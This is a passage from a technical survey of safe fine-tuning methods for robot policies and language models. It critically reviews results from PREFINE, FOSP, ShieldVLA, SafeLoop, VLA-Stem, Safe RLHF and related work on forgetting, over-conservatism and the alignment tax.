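Engineers can also keep the data anchor but remove the violations from the data. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) comb「ined this with preference training, using 100 recorded episodes with high reward and low cost, and 20 with high cost. It needs no new trials or trained cost critic, only a judgement of which episodes are safe.

At each recorded state, the current policy proposes an alternative to the recorded action. If the recording is safe, the method treats the recorded action as the better one, $a^+$, and the proposal as the worse one, $a^-$. For unsafe recordings it does the reverse. It then compares how far the policy has moved towards each action since the reference:

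$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}.$$

The loss on a safe recording is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta) - \mu \ln \pi(a^+ \mid s),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a logit to a probability. The first term rewards a shift towards the better action, and here $\beta$ sets how sharply it does so. The second, with weight $\mu$, makes the policy imitate the safe recording. Unsafe recordings have only the first term, so the policy never imitates them.

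The table shows six of the 12 simulated tasks. Verma and colleagues scaled the costs so that the limit is 1 and averaged the results over three cost thresholds. Each cell gives the reward, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | Reference | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.93 (8.04) | 0.93 (0.13) |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 0.99 (8.01) | 0.86 (0.15) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 0.93 (8.24) | 0.66 (0.33) |
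| Point robot, goals | 0.64 (2.82) | 0.40 (0.24) |
| Ball, running | 0.95 (3.88) | 0.41 (0.41) |
| Car, circle | 0.97 (4.58) | 0.54 (1.23) |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 0.87 (5.65) | 0.65 (0.36) |

The method brought 11 of the 12 policies within the limit, but average reward fell by a quarter. Verma and colleagues describe the reward loss as minimal, which is true for the ant but not on average. Some of the average loss may be unavoidable, since every reference policy started well over the limit, but over-conservatism probably contributed, because the 11 safe policies used at most 42% of their budgets.

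Results from other methods in the same experiments confirm that part of the loss was avoidable on at least one task. For the point robot, preference learning without the imitation term earned 0.46 at a cost of 0.95, compared with 0.40 for the full method. On the car's circle task, SafeDICE, an offline imitation method, earned 0.62 at a cost of 0.91. It was better and safer than the fine-tuned policy, which still exceeded the cost limit.

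The imitation term was essential to the method. When Verma and colleagues removed it and kept only the preference term, cost fell further but return collapsed within 10,000 training steps. One reason may be that many of the preference labels were wrong. The method labels the policy's proposal as more dangerous than a safe recording and safer than an unsafe one, which is not always true. By the researchers' count, about 70% of the half-cheetah labels were wrong early in training and 62% later. Imitation gives the policy a target that does not depend on these labels.

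Imitating the safe recordings was not enough on its own either. On the half-cheetah task, a policy trained only this way had a reward of 0.57 and a cost of 4.10. Small deviations from a recording can lead to states that no safe recording contains, where imitation provides no guidance.

### Adding a second policy

A frozen reference cannot forget anything. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *FOSP*, therefore keep it in use and train a second policy beside it. In each state, both policies propose an action, and the robot chooses between them at random, with probabilities that favour the higher score:

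$$P(a_i) \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{\tilde Q(s, a_i)}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad \tilde Q = \frac{Q_R}{Q_R^{\max}} - \frac{Q_C}{Q_C^{\max}}.$$

$Q_R$ and $Q_C$ are the critics' estimates of future reward and cost, and dividing each by its largest possible value puts them on the same scale. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the choice more decisive.

Suppose the second policy's success probability in room B has dropped to 0.63, while the frozen policy's is still 0.90. If the critics' scores equal these probabilities and $\alpha = 0.1$, the robot follows the frozen policy on 94% of trips and succeeds on 88% of all trips. The frozen weights retain the old ability, but the robot uses it only if the critics rate it correctly. A critic that has trained only in room A since fine-tuning began may be wrong about room B.

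The frozen policy also still proposes unsafe actions. If it proposes the fast route in room A and the second policy proposes the slow one, the fast route scores 0.6 and the slow route 0.7 when the largest possible reward and cost are both 1. The robot then takes the fast route 27% of the time. This rule has no cost budget, so it trades reward against cost at a fixed rate, like the penalties that failed on the circle task.

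Before this stage, Cao and colleagues train the first policy on recorded data with an anchor that changes from state to state. It multiplies the probability of each recorded action by

$$w = (1 - u)\,e^{\beta_1 A_R} + u\,e^{-\beta_2 A_C},$$

where $u$ is the estimated probability of a violation from the current state on. When $u$ is near zero, reward determines the weight, and when it is near 1, only cost does. During online fine-tuning they drop the anchor to recorded behaviour for the second policy and rely on the frozen one to prevent an early collapse.

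They tested the method on five navigation tasks in which the robot sees only camera images. Online fine-tuning raised average reward from 11.1 to 16.2 and cut average cost from 7.6 to 0.5. Reward rose on every task while cost fell, so the first policies were well below the reward-cost frontier, and the results give little evidence of how much reward a tighter constraint would take away. Fine-tuning the first policy directly, without a second one, made the transition from recorded to live data less stable on the one task where they tested it.

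Cao and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to reach targets past obstacles that its recorded data did not include. Over three tasks with 20 trials each, success rose from 30% to 58% after 40 training steps, and collisions fell from 53% of trials to 23%. During fine-tuning the arm still collided in about 42% of trials, which would be unacceptable near people. They did not report whether the arm still performed its original tasks as well as before, so these experiments do not measure forgetting.

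Their tests of the recorded data also qualify the advice to replay only safe behaviour. The policy became too aggressive and often broke the constraint when most of the recordings were safe, and it became over-conservative when most were unsafe. Their method learns to predict costs from the recordings, and it does this badly when either safe or unsafe examples are scarce. Safe recordings are suitable for imitation, but a cost predictor also needs examples of violations.

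## Correcting only the states that need it

Weakening an anchor only where the reference policy is unsafe requires knowing which states those are. Safety penalties have a similar problem, because a Lagrangian method uses the same multiplier in every state. A hazard in room A therefore also raises the penalty in room B. If the cost advantages were exact, this would have no direct effect in room B, because no action there changes the cost. But the critic's estimates contain errors, and the multiplier magnifies them. At $\lambda = 10$, an error of 0.03 in a cost advantage counts as much as 0.3 of reward, which is the whole difference in success between the two routes in room A. The policy can therefore become too cautious in states that need no correction. The alternative is to estimate, in each state, whether the robot can still stay safe, and to correct the policy only where it cannot or barely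 can.

### The reachability value

Let the *safety margin* $\ell(s)$ be a number that is negative when state $s$ violates the limit and zero or positive otherwise, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance. The *reachability value* of a state is the worst future margin under the best policy:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

If $V(s)$ is zero or positive, some policy can keep the robot safe from $s$ onwards. If it is negative, every policy will eventually break the limit, even if the robot is safe now. Expected total cost differs from $V(s)$ because it adds up violations instead of taking the worst one, and it depends on the current policy instead of the best one.

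When each action has a certain outcome, the value satisfies a simple update rule, which *CrossSafe* (2026) uses for safety filters that work across different robots:

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one after the best next action, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the delivery robot is at the top of a ramp that leads down to a glass door. It can wait or set off. Once it is on the ramp, its brakes cannot hold it, so it rolls into the door and stays there.

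| State | Margin | Possible next states | Value | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | Top, ramp | 2 | 2 |
| Ramp | 1 | Door | −1 | −0.8 |
| Door | −1 | Door | −1 | −1 |

The margin on the ramp is still positive, but the value there is $\min\{1, -1\} = -1$ because no action can prevent the collision. At the top the value is 2, since the robot can wait. At the top, the policy therefore needs correcting only if it is about to make the robot set off.

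The simple rule is hard to learn from. If a critic starts with an estimate of 0 at the top, the rule returns $\min\{2, \max\{0, -1\}\} = 0$, so the estimate never reaches 2. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, connected this kind of safety analysis to reinforcement learning, and their discounted rule solves the problem:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

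If all estimates start at zero, the estimate at the top now rises to 0.2, then 0.38, and eventually to 2. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that the discounted rule has exactly one solution, which approaches the original value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

A smaller $\gamma$ can make the value misleading. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted versions for changing what the value means. If the ramp were $k$ steps long with a margin of 1 throughout, the discounted value at its start would be $1 - 2\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.95$ this is positive for any ramp of 14 steps or more, so the critic would rate the robot as safe even though a collision was already certain.

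### A gate between reward and safety

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use the discounted value to fine-tune VLA models. Their safety critic $Q_S(o,a)$ estimates the value of taking action $a$ after seeing camera image $o$. During each policy update, the critic rates the policy's average action $\bar a$ and the rating determines which loss applies:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \text{PPO loss on task reward} & \text{if } Q_S(o,\bar a) > \delta, \\ -\beta\, Q_S(o,\bar a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

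Training ignores safety when the critic's rating is above the threshold $\delta$, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.2 in the experiments. Otherwise, it ignores reward and changes the action in whatever direction raises the rating. The finished policy runs without the critic or the gate.

The method still has a multiplier, the weight $\beta$, which is adjusted to a cost budget by the usual Lagrangian rule and kept between 0.5 and 15. Because $\beta$ applies only in flagged states, an overshoot does not directly distort the updates in other states, but it can still affect those states indirectly through shared weights. In our two-weight network, a correction in room A lowers the shared weight $\theta_2$ even if the gate never flags a state in room B.

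The critic trains at the same time as the policy and adapts as the policy changes. It learns from a store of up to 500,000 recent steps, so it can reuse rare violations many times. But it can only learn about states that the policy visits. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists catastrophic forgetting among the obstacles to guaranteeing safety with learned values.

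The test is also weaker when outcomes are random, because the critic averages over them. Suppose the margin in room A is 1 after a clean trip and −1 after a clip. Ignoring discounting, the fast route has a value of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so a gate with a threshold of 0.1 would pass it even though the robot clips the hazard on 40% of trips. If a clip had a margin of −2, the value would be −0.2 and the gate would flag the route.

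#### Scoring camera frames

A robot that only has cameras cannot measure its safety margin directly. Tayal and Nambi estimate it with a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which rates every frame from 0 to 1 on five questions. For the wheeled robot these cover:

- how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5)
- whether the robot is touching it (5)
- whether the robot is heading towards it (4)
- how much room there is to manoeuvre (3)
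- how much of the obstacle is out of sight (2).

They chose separate questions because a single safety rating from 1 to 10 mixes unrelated factors, and its scale can drift between scenes. The weighted sum $\rho$ needs a zero point. The only label is whether anything unsafe happened during the episode, and it is applied to every frame, including calm frames early in a run that later ends in a collision. A logistic regression estimates the probability $\sigma(a\rho + b)$ that a frame comes from an unsafe episode. The margin is $\hat\ell = -(a\rho + b)$, which is zero where that probability is one half.

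The resulting scores are poor at separating individual safe and unsafe frames. On TurtleBot frames shortly before contact, the scorer ranked an unsafe frame as more dangerous than a safe one 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A larger model then examined pairs that the scorer had ranked wrongly and proposed two more questions, which raised the figure to 61%. On Safety-CHORES, the household benchmark from the SafeVLA paper, the figure was 55%, though the inherited labels make that test harder than it should be.

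Surprisingly, the quality of the scorer hardly affected success. A smaller model ranked the TurtleBot frames no better than chance with the original five questions, and with 55% accuracy with seven. A policy trained with the smaller scorer had a safe success rate of 56% and a cost of 7.6, compared with 54% and 6.9 for the larger one. Either the critic can average out very noisy scores, or much of the benefit comes from something other than the scores' accuracy.

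#### Five environments

Tayal and Nambi tested the method in five simulated environments, with 200 evaluation episodes in each. In Dubins-VL, a small network steers a car around round obstacles. In TurtleBot-Nav, a wheeled robot drives to a coloured ball past a cylinder. In Franka-Reach, a robot arm reaches for a target beside a cylinder. The other two environments are Safety-CHORES tasks. Their success rate counts only episodes that reach the goal with no violation, which we have called safe success. The table gives this rate, with the average safety cost in brackets.

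| Environment | Unconstrained | SafeVLA's method | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 8% (45.7) | 22% (2.66) | 32% (1.30) |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 30% (22.2) | 34% (14.6) | 54% (6.90) |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 45% (13.2) | 59% (1.82) | 68% (1.44) |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 15% (14.1) | 34% (8.98) | 49% (5.50) |
| Franka-Reach | 10% (45.0) | 34% (13.4) | 45% (3.50) |

ShieldVLA beat SafeVLA's method on both measures in every environment. The gain was about four standard errors on TurtleBot and just under two on Safety-CHORES navigation. ShieldVLA's success rates varied by three to five points across three training runs per environment.

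The average gain in safe success is 13 percentage points, as the paper reports. The paper also reports a 57% average cut in safety cost, but the costs in its results table give 47%. The 57% figure is correct only if the cost on Dubins-VL was zero, as the text states, but the table lists 1.3.

Only safe successes count in these results, so they cannot show whether the gate reduced raw success. SafeVLA had 86.5% raw success at finding objects in its own paper but 59% safe success on the navigation task here. If the two test sets are comparable, nearly a third of its successes involved a violation.

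ShieldVLA also sometimes exceeded its cost budget. Its average cost was 3.5 against a budget of 2 on Franka-Reach, and 6.9 against a budget of 3 on TurtleBot, although TurtleBot evaluation episodes could last four times as long as training episodes.

A stricter gate doesn't necessarily reduce success much. In a separate test on Dubins-VL, raising $\delta$ from 0 to 0.15 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.08, while success fell from 42% to 41%. At $\delta = 0.2$, success was 37%.

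#### Which part of the method helps

To isolate the gate's effect on TurtleBot, Tayal and Nambi replaced the gate with a Lagrangian penalty and kept the trained critic and frame scores fixed.

| Training method on TurtleBot | Safe success | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA's method | 34% | 14.6 |
| ShieldVLA's critic with a Lagrangian penalty | 33% | 7.8 |
| ShieldVLA's critic with the gate | 54% | 6.9 |

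Most of the reduction in cost came with the change of critic and cost signal, and all of the gain in success came with the gate. But the experiment does not quite test whether a penalty applied everywhere makes a policy overly cautious. The penalty was $\lambda \max(0, -Q_S)$, which is zero wherever the critic rates the action as safe, so the penalty, like the gate, acted only in unsafe states. The gate mainly stopped reward from competing with safety in those states. It also took effect slightly earlier, at a value of 0.1 instead of 0.

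Another comparison replaced the frame scores with a binary signal from the simulator, which set the margin to +1 when safe and −5 in a collision. Safe success fell from 54% to 31% on TurtleBot and from 45% to 25% on Franka-Reach, but costs fell too, as is usual with over-conservatism. On Safety-CHORES navigation, the two signals produced similar safe success rates (65% for binary, 68% for frame scores). On fetching, the binary signal produced a higher safe success rate, 60% against 49%, despite a higher average cost.

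Tayal and Nambi attribute the losses to a gate that activates too early, because a binary margin contains no information about distance. Differences between their critics may also contribute. On Safety-CHORES, the critic evaluates each state as if the robot will take the safest available action next, as the reachability value requires. On TurtleBot and Franka-Reach, it evaluates each state as if the robot will follow its current policy. It therefore flags every state from which the current policy will soon collide, including those from which a better policy could escape, and a margin of −5 makes it flag collisions further ahead. This explanation is plausible, but four environments are too few to confirm it.

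ShieldVLA's advantage persisted when the researchers changed colours and lighting. On TurtleBot, new obstacle colours raised the cost of SafeVLA's method from 14.6 to 22.6, but ShieldVLA's only from 6.9 to 7.8. The paper attributes this to the critic becoming more cautious in unfamiliar scenes and the gate activating earlier. This explanation cannot be right if the policy runs without the critic and gate, so the cause of the robustness is still unknown.

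None of the experiments used a physical robot or tested an ability that fine-tuning had left out, so they provide no evidence about forgetting.

### Leaving the policy frozen

The surest way to prevent forgetting is to leave the policy's weights unchanged and correct its actions while it runs. If the delivery robot had a filter that intervened only near the hazard in room A, its success rate in room B would stay at 0.90. Three methods do this for VLA models, each requiring more training than the one before.

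#### Correcting each action

VLSA, the filter by Hu and colleagues, needs no new training. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the object that the arm is most likely to hit. An object detector and depth cameras then locate it, and the method fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper. Let $h$ be the gap between them. At every step, the filter chooses the action closest to the VLA model's proposal that satisfies

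$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -10\,h.$$

The gripper may approach at up to 50 cm per second when the gap is 5 cm and up to 10 cm per second when the gap is 1 cm, but it may not approach any further when the gap is zero. If the proposed action already satisfies this condition, the robot executes it unchanged. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

On Hu and colleagues' own benchmark, the share of collision-free episodes rose from 17% to 69%. Collisions persisted because the guarantee holds only if the model identifies the right object and the ellipsoid covers all of it. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

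#### Going back to a safe position

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns the robot to an earlier position instead of correcting individual actions. A predictor takes three recent camera frames, the joint positions and the proposed action, and estimates the probability of a hazard and the time until it occurs. It makes separate estimates for the robot's body (collisions, getting stuck, uncontrolled motion) and for objects (dropping them or knocking them over). About once a second, a small controller uses these estimates to decide whether to continue, save the current position or move the arm back to a saved one. The VLA model then samples new actions, which may avoid the hazard.

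They ran 24 simulated tasks with 16 random seeds each. The table shows results with the VLA model π0, as percentages of episodes.

| Method | Success | Body hazards | Object hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4 | 20.8 | 30.2 |
| New actions without moving back | 60.4 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Existing failure detector with backtracking | 58.0 | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| SafeLoop | 59.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Simply stopping at a predicted hazard also avoided harm but left success near zero. Sampling new actions on the spot did little about body hazards, because a wedged arm must be freed before a new plan can help.

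The VLA model reached each saved position by itself, so going back to one is less likely than a sideways correction to put the robot somewhere unfamiliar. This may be why success did not fall. It did not rise much either, because most of the remaining failures were unrelated to hazards. The time spent moving back also did not count towards the policy's step limit, so the success figures do not reflect this delay.

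On three tasks with real arms and 25 attempts each, hazards fell by about 78% and the success rate did not change. Lou and colleagues adapted the predictor to real images but reused the controller from simulation. They acknowledge that moving the arm back cannot repair a broken cup, and that a policy that reliably makes a mistake may repeat it after the arm moves back.

#### A small policy that adjusts the plan

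*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small policy, with about 4.6 million weights, to a frozen VLA model. The VLA model plans eight steps ahead, and the small policy uses that plan, the joint positions and the positions of nearby obstacles to choose the actions that the robot executes. The small policy learns by PPO from rewards for completing the task, avoiding collisions and staying near the planned path.

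The path reward depends on the robot's distance from the nearest part of the path still ahead, not from the point where the robot should be at that moment. The robot can therefore wait for a moving obstacle or go around a fixed one without losing much reward. When the researchers instead rewarded matching the VLA model's action at every step, average success on one task fell from 63% to 30%.

Training starts without obstacles, then adds fixed ones and finally moving ones. A teacher policy that also receives the target's position learns first. The deployed policy then learns partly by staying close to the teacher's action probabilities.

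In scenes without obstacles, the combined system succeeded at least as often as the VLA model alone on all three tasks (73% against 72%, 71% against 61%, and 75% against 75%). Freezing the VLA model alone does not guarantee this, because the small policy produces every action and could spoil a good plan. It is still unknown whether the combined system also preserves abilities outside its three training tasks.

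### Fewer collisions without more completed tasks

Zou and colleagues compared their method with VLSA and with ordinary fine-tuning on obstacle-avoidance demonstrations. The version of VLSA they tested also protects part of the arm. The table shows safe success with fixed obstacles and, in brackets, the share of episodes with a collision. Each entry covers 3,200 episodes.

| Method | Pick up a cube | Stow an object | Stack cubes |
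|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 3% (88%) | 0% (59%) | 17% (73%) |
| Fine-tuned on avoidance | 28% (44%) | 1% (22%) | 1% (75%) |
| π0.5 with VLSA | 15% (23%) | 35% (26%) | 23% (38%) |
| VLA-Stem | 52% (23%) | 58% (18%) | 51% (34%) |

On the cube-picking task, VLSA collided slightly less often than VLA-Stem (22.5% and 23.2% of episodes) but succeeded less than a third as often. VLSA neither collided nor got the cube into place in 62% of episodes, compared with 25% for VLA-Stem.

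Zou and colleagues examined these failures and found that small corrections during a grasp made the gripper miss, while large detours took the arm to positions from which the VLA model could not resume the task. With moving obstacles, some runs avoided a collision only because the task failed before the arm reached the obstacle. In an extreme case, the small policy trained without the VLA model's plan collided in only 1.6% of episodes with moving obstacles but never completed the task.

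A low collision rate can therefore mean that the policy does very little. Hu and colleagues found that their filter raised average success, so a filter's effect on success depends on how often its corrections interrupt a delicate action. VLA-Stem also had the advantage of roughly 80 million simulated training steps with a reward for completing the task, whereas VLSA had no such training. Both used exact obstacle positions from the simulator. On a real robot arm, with 15 trials per setting, VLA-Stem cut collisions from 73–100% to 20–40% and raised success from 0–20% to 47–60%.

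The fine-tuned policies show why one might freeze the VLA model. Each was trained on 1,500 avoidance demonstrations for its task, but they did worse than the original model at stacking cubes and collided about as often. Some also failed to grasp irregular objects, such as a carrot, that the original often picked up. This looks like forgetting, but the paper reports no results for these policies in scenes without obstacles, which would test for it directly. Fine-tuning did help with stowing objects among moving obstacles, raising success from 3% to 48%, compared with 17% for VLSA.

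### Preparing the policy for corrections

Another way to handle unfamiliar positions is to train the policy on them before adding the filter. Huang and colleagues, whose drawer experiment showed that most of the success lost to a filter was avoidable, started each task with 50 direct demonstrations and added 150 more. In the version described earlier, the additional demonstrations avoided a blocking obstacle. In another, the demonstrator took curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way.

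On the other task, putting a sponge in a basket, π0.5 with the filter succeeded in 5% of 20 trials when trained only on direct demonstrations. This rose to 65% with curved and offset paths and to 75% with obstacle avoidance. On the drawer task, the version trained without blocking obstacles reached 75%. Most of the benefit therefore came from variety in the paths, and the demonstrator did not need to know what obstacle the robot would meet. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, both versions still reached at least 50% on the sponge task.

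Some of this robustness carried over between tasks. A model trained on 100 varied demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 direct demonstrations of the drawer task closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% for a model trained only on direct demonstrations.

The policies still need the filter after training on varied demonstrations. Without it, the sponge policies avoided collisions in 80% of trials after training on curved and offset paths, and in 65% after training on obstacle avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35% without the filter but stayed at 100% with it.

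Training on the additional demonstrations changes the VLA model's weights, so this approach gives up the main benefit of a frozen policy. Huang and colleagues tested only the two tasks in their training data, so their results do not show whether the model kept its other skills.

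## Capability lost when language models are trained for safety

Most of the robot studies tested only the tasks they trained on, so they could not measure forgetting. Forgetting is easier to measure in language models because standard tests exist for mathematics, translation, reading comprehension and many other abilities unrelated to the safety limit.

The earlier definitions also apply to language models. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of one. For many purposes we can treat a whole answer as one action. Return is a helpfulness score or accuracy on a test. Safety cost is a harmfulness score for each answer, and the budget limits the average of these scores.

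### The alignment tax and over-refusal

The *alignment tax* is the ability a model loses when developers train it to be safer or to match human preferences. For reasoning, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in accuracy after safety training, or zero if accuracy did not fall. *Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. These losses roughly match the earlier categories, as follows.

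| Request | Effect of safety training | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a crime | The model declines | Unavoidable drop |
| A harmless question about a crime | The model declines (over-refusal) | Over-conservatism |
| A maths problem | The model gets it wrong | Usually forgetting |

The first row counts as a loss only if the helpfulness score rewards complete answers to harmful questions, as some scores do.

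*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss of capability that safety training "will inevitably" cause. This is doubtful for maths, because a model reads the prompt before it answers and so could refuse harmful requests while solving equations exactly as before. The safety constraint does not apply to maths problems, so a loss there is avoidable unless the network is too small to hold both behaviours. Wrong answers alone do not prove that a model has forgotten how to do maths, because it may still have the skill but have learned to cut its reasoning short.

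### Safe RLHF

The usual way to train a model on preferences is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People have to weigh both helpfulness and harmlessness in a single comparison, and the two can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful.

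In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators labelled each answer harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the safety rankings, compared with 62% when a single ranking covered both.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the safety data train a cost model $C$ with the loss

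$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(C(y^+) - C(y^-)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(s^+ C(y^+)\big) + \ln\sigma\big(s^- C(y^-)\big)\big].$$

Here $y^+$ is the more harmful answer of a pair, and each $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The second pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. This zero point lets the training compare the model's cost with a budget.

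Dai and colleagues limited the average cost, not the cost of each answer. A limit of zero on the average is weak because very harmless answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If three answers in ten are harmful with a cost of +2 and the other seven have a cost of −2, the average is −0.8, which meets the limit. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.

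#### The multiplier update

Safe RLHF alternates between the policy and the multiplier like other Lagrangian methods, but it takes the gradient step on the logarithm of $\lambda$:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the excess cost and $\alpha$ the step size. This keeps $\lambda$ positive without a separate rule. It also makes the change in $\lambda$ roughly proportional to $\lambda^2$, so a large multiplier comes down quickly once the model is within budget, unlike the multiplier in room A.

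$\lambda$ accelerates in the same way when it rises. If it started at 1 and the excess cost stayed at 1, then with the later rounds' step size of 0.04 it would pass 5 after 21 updates and 100 after 27. The method therefore depends on the cost falling before $\lambda$ grows very large.

Two anchors hold the model near its starting point. One is replay of the instruction data that the model originally learned from. The other is a KL penalty with weight $\beta = 0.1$, half of it subtracted from the reward and half added to the cost. The policy loss divides by $1 + \lambda$, so the weight of the penalty is

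$$\frac{\beta/2 + \lambda\beta/2}{1+\lambda} = \frac{\beta}{2}$$

whatever the value of $\lambda$. If the whole penalty were in the reward, a rising multiplier would weaken the anchor just when the policy was changing fastest.

#### Results

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, which has 7 billion weights and had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples. On prompts chosen largely to test safety, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over the three rounds.

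Helpfulness rose as well. Dai and colleagues rated the models on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to turn wins and losses into ratings. With human judges, helpfulness rose by 364 points and harmlessness by 238. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268. On the usual version of the scale, a model with a 245-point lead wins about 80% of comparisons.

They also tried seven fixed penalty rates, from 0.01 to 100. Rates of 0.5 or less and rates of 5 or more improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Rates of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable multiplier did.

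As with SafeVLA, the gain does not rule out that the constraint reduced capability, because the starting model was far from the best available. Dai and colleagues also preferred judgements of individual answers to traditional benchmarks, which they considered poor measures of alignment. Those judgements cannot show whether the model became worse at translation or arithmetic.

Later methods change the constraint or the training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF, which replaces the average-based constraint with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and SafeDPO, which uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method leaves the model frozen and trades off reward against cost during generation, so it cannot erase anything from the weights.

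### Safe RLHF-V and a capped multiplier

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, extended the method to models that read images as well as text. They found that ordinary multiplier updates could make these models collapse, so they kept $\lambda$ below a fixed maximum:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\nu_{\max},\; \max(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\, e)\big).$$

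They call this maximum a *budget bound*, although it limits the multiplier $\lambda$, not the safety cost. Their appendix gives Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule without the cap. In their training curve, the starting model exceeded the cost limit and $\lambda$ quickly reached the cap. $\lambda$ stayed there while harmful answers became rarer, then oscillated while the cost was near the limit, and finally fell to zero.

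In the earlier simulation of room A, $\lambda$ peaked at 2.04 and the robot almost stopped using the fast route. Capping $\lambda$ at 1 means the robot's use of that route falls only to about 12%, so its success never drops below 0.73. But the robot first meets the budget after 46 updates instead of 18. With a cap below 0.75, the value at which the two routes tie, it would never meet the budget. A cap therefore reduces over-conservatism but prolongs the violations, and an engineer has to set it without knowing the slope of the frontier.

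Ji and colleagues trained three models with 7 billion weights each (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL) and tested them on five sets of safety prompts. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before training, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The models trained with Safe RLHF-V won more than half of the comparisons for both safety and helpfulness in all 15 combinations of model and test set. Their average win rates were 68% for safety and 72% for helpfulness.

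The paper's abstract reports gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. The metric is a win rate, so these figures do not mean that harmful answers fell by a third.

Safe RLHF-V had the advantage of improving both helpfulness and safety, but other methods made the models safer. With LLaVA-1.5 on the researchers' own test set, Safe RLHF-V won 58% of the safety comparisons, compared with 79% for preference training on safety data alone and 96% for PPO on safety alone.

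The scoring rules help explain how both safety and helpfulness could rise. GPT-4o had to ignore safety when it judged helpfulness, so a full answer to a harmful question could score 3 out of 3, while a bare refusal scored 0 and a refusal that suggested a useful next step could score 1. Refusing harmful questions therefore unavoidably lowers the helpfulness score, but a model can recover some of the loss by refusing more helpfully. A weak starting model also has more room to improve.

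Adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ also made its starting value less important. On Qwen2-VL, results with a fixed multiplier varied widely with its value, and extreme values made the model produce gibberish. When $\lambda$ was updated, both win rates ended near 70% from every starting value tested. In SafeDojo's short run, by contrast, a high starting value ruined the policy.

The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model 54.5%, barely better than guessing. The cost model reached 79.3% with 15,000 pairs.

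### Measuring and reducing the tax by averaging weights

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined whether preference training damages unrelated abilities by testing a model on standard benchmarks during training. The model was OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion weights and had already been trained to follow instructions. For each prompt it produced several answers, a reward model picked the best, and the model learned to imitate that answer. The preferences covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so any loss can't be attributed to safety training alone.

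As the reward rose, translation from French and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved and then declined. None of these tests requires a harmful answer, so Lin and colleagues treat the declines, known as the alignment tax, as catastrophic forgetting.

They compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, LoRA, and penalising changes to the outputs. All of them reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. Almost everywhere, the best compromise came from *weight averaging*, which needs no further training:

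$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}.$$

Averaging also beat replaying pre-training text on two of the three groups of benchmarks. The replayed text was up to four times as large as the RLHF data but only about 0.01% of the pre-training text, which is too small a sample to cover everything a language model can do.

#### When averaging helps

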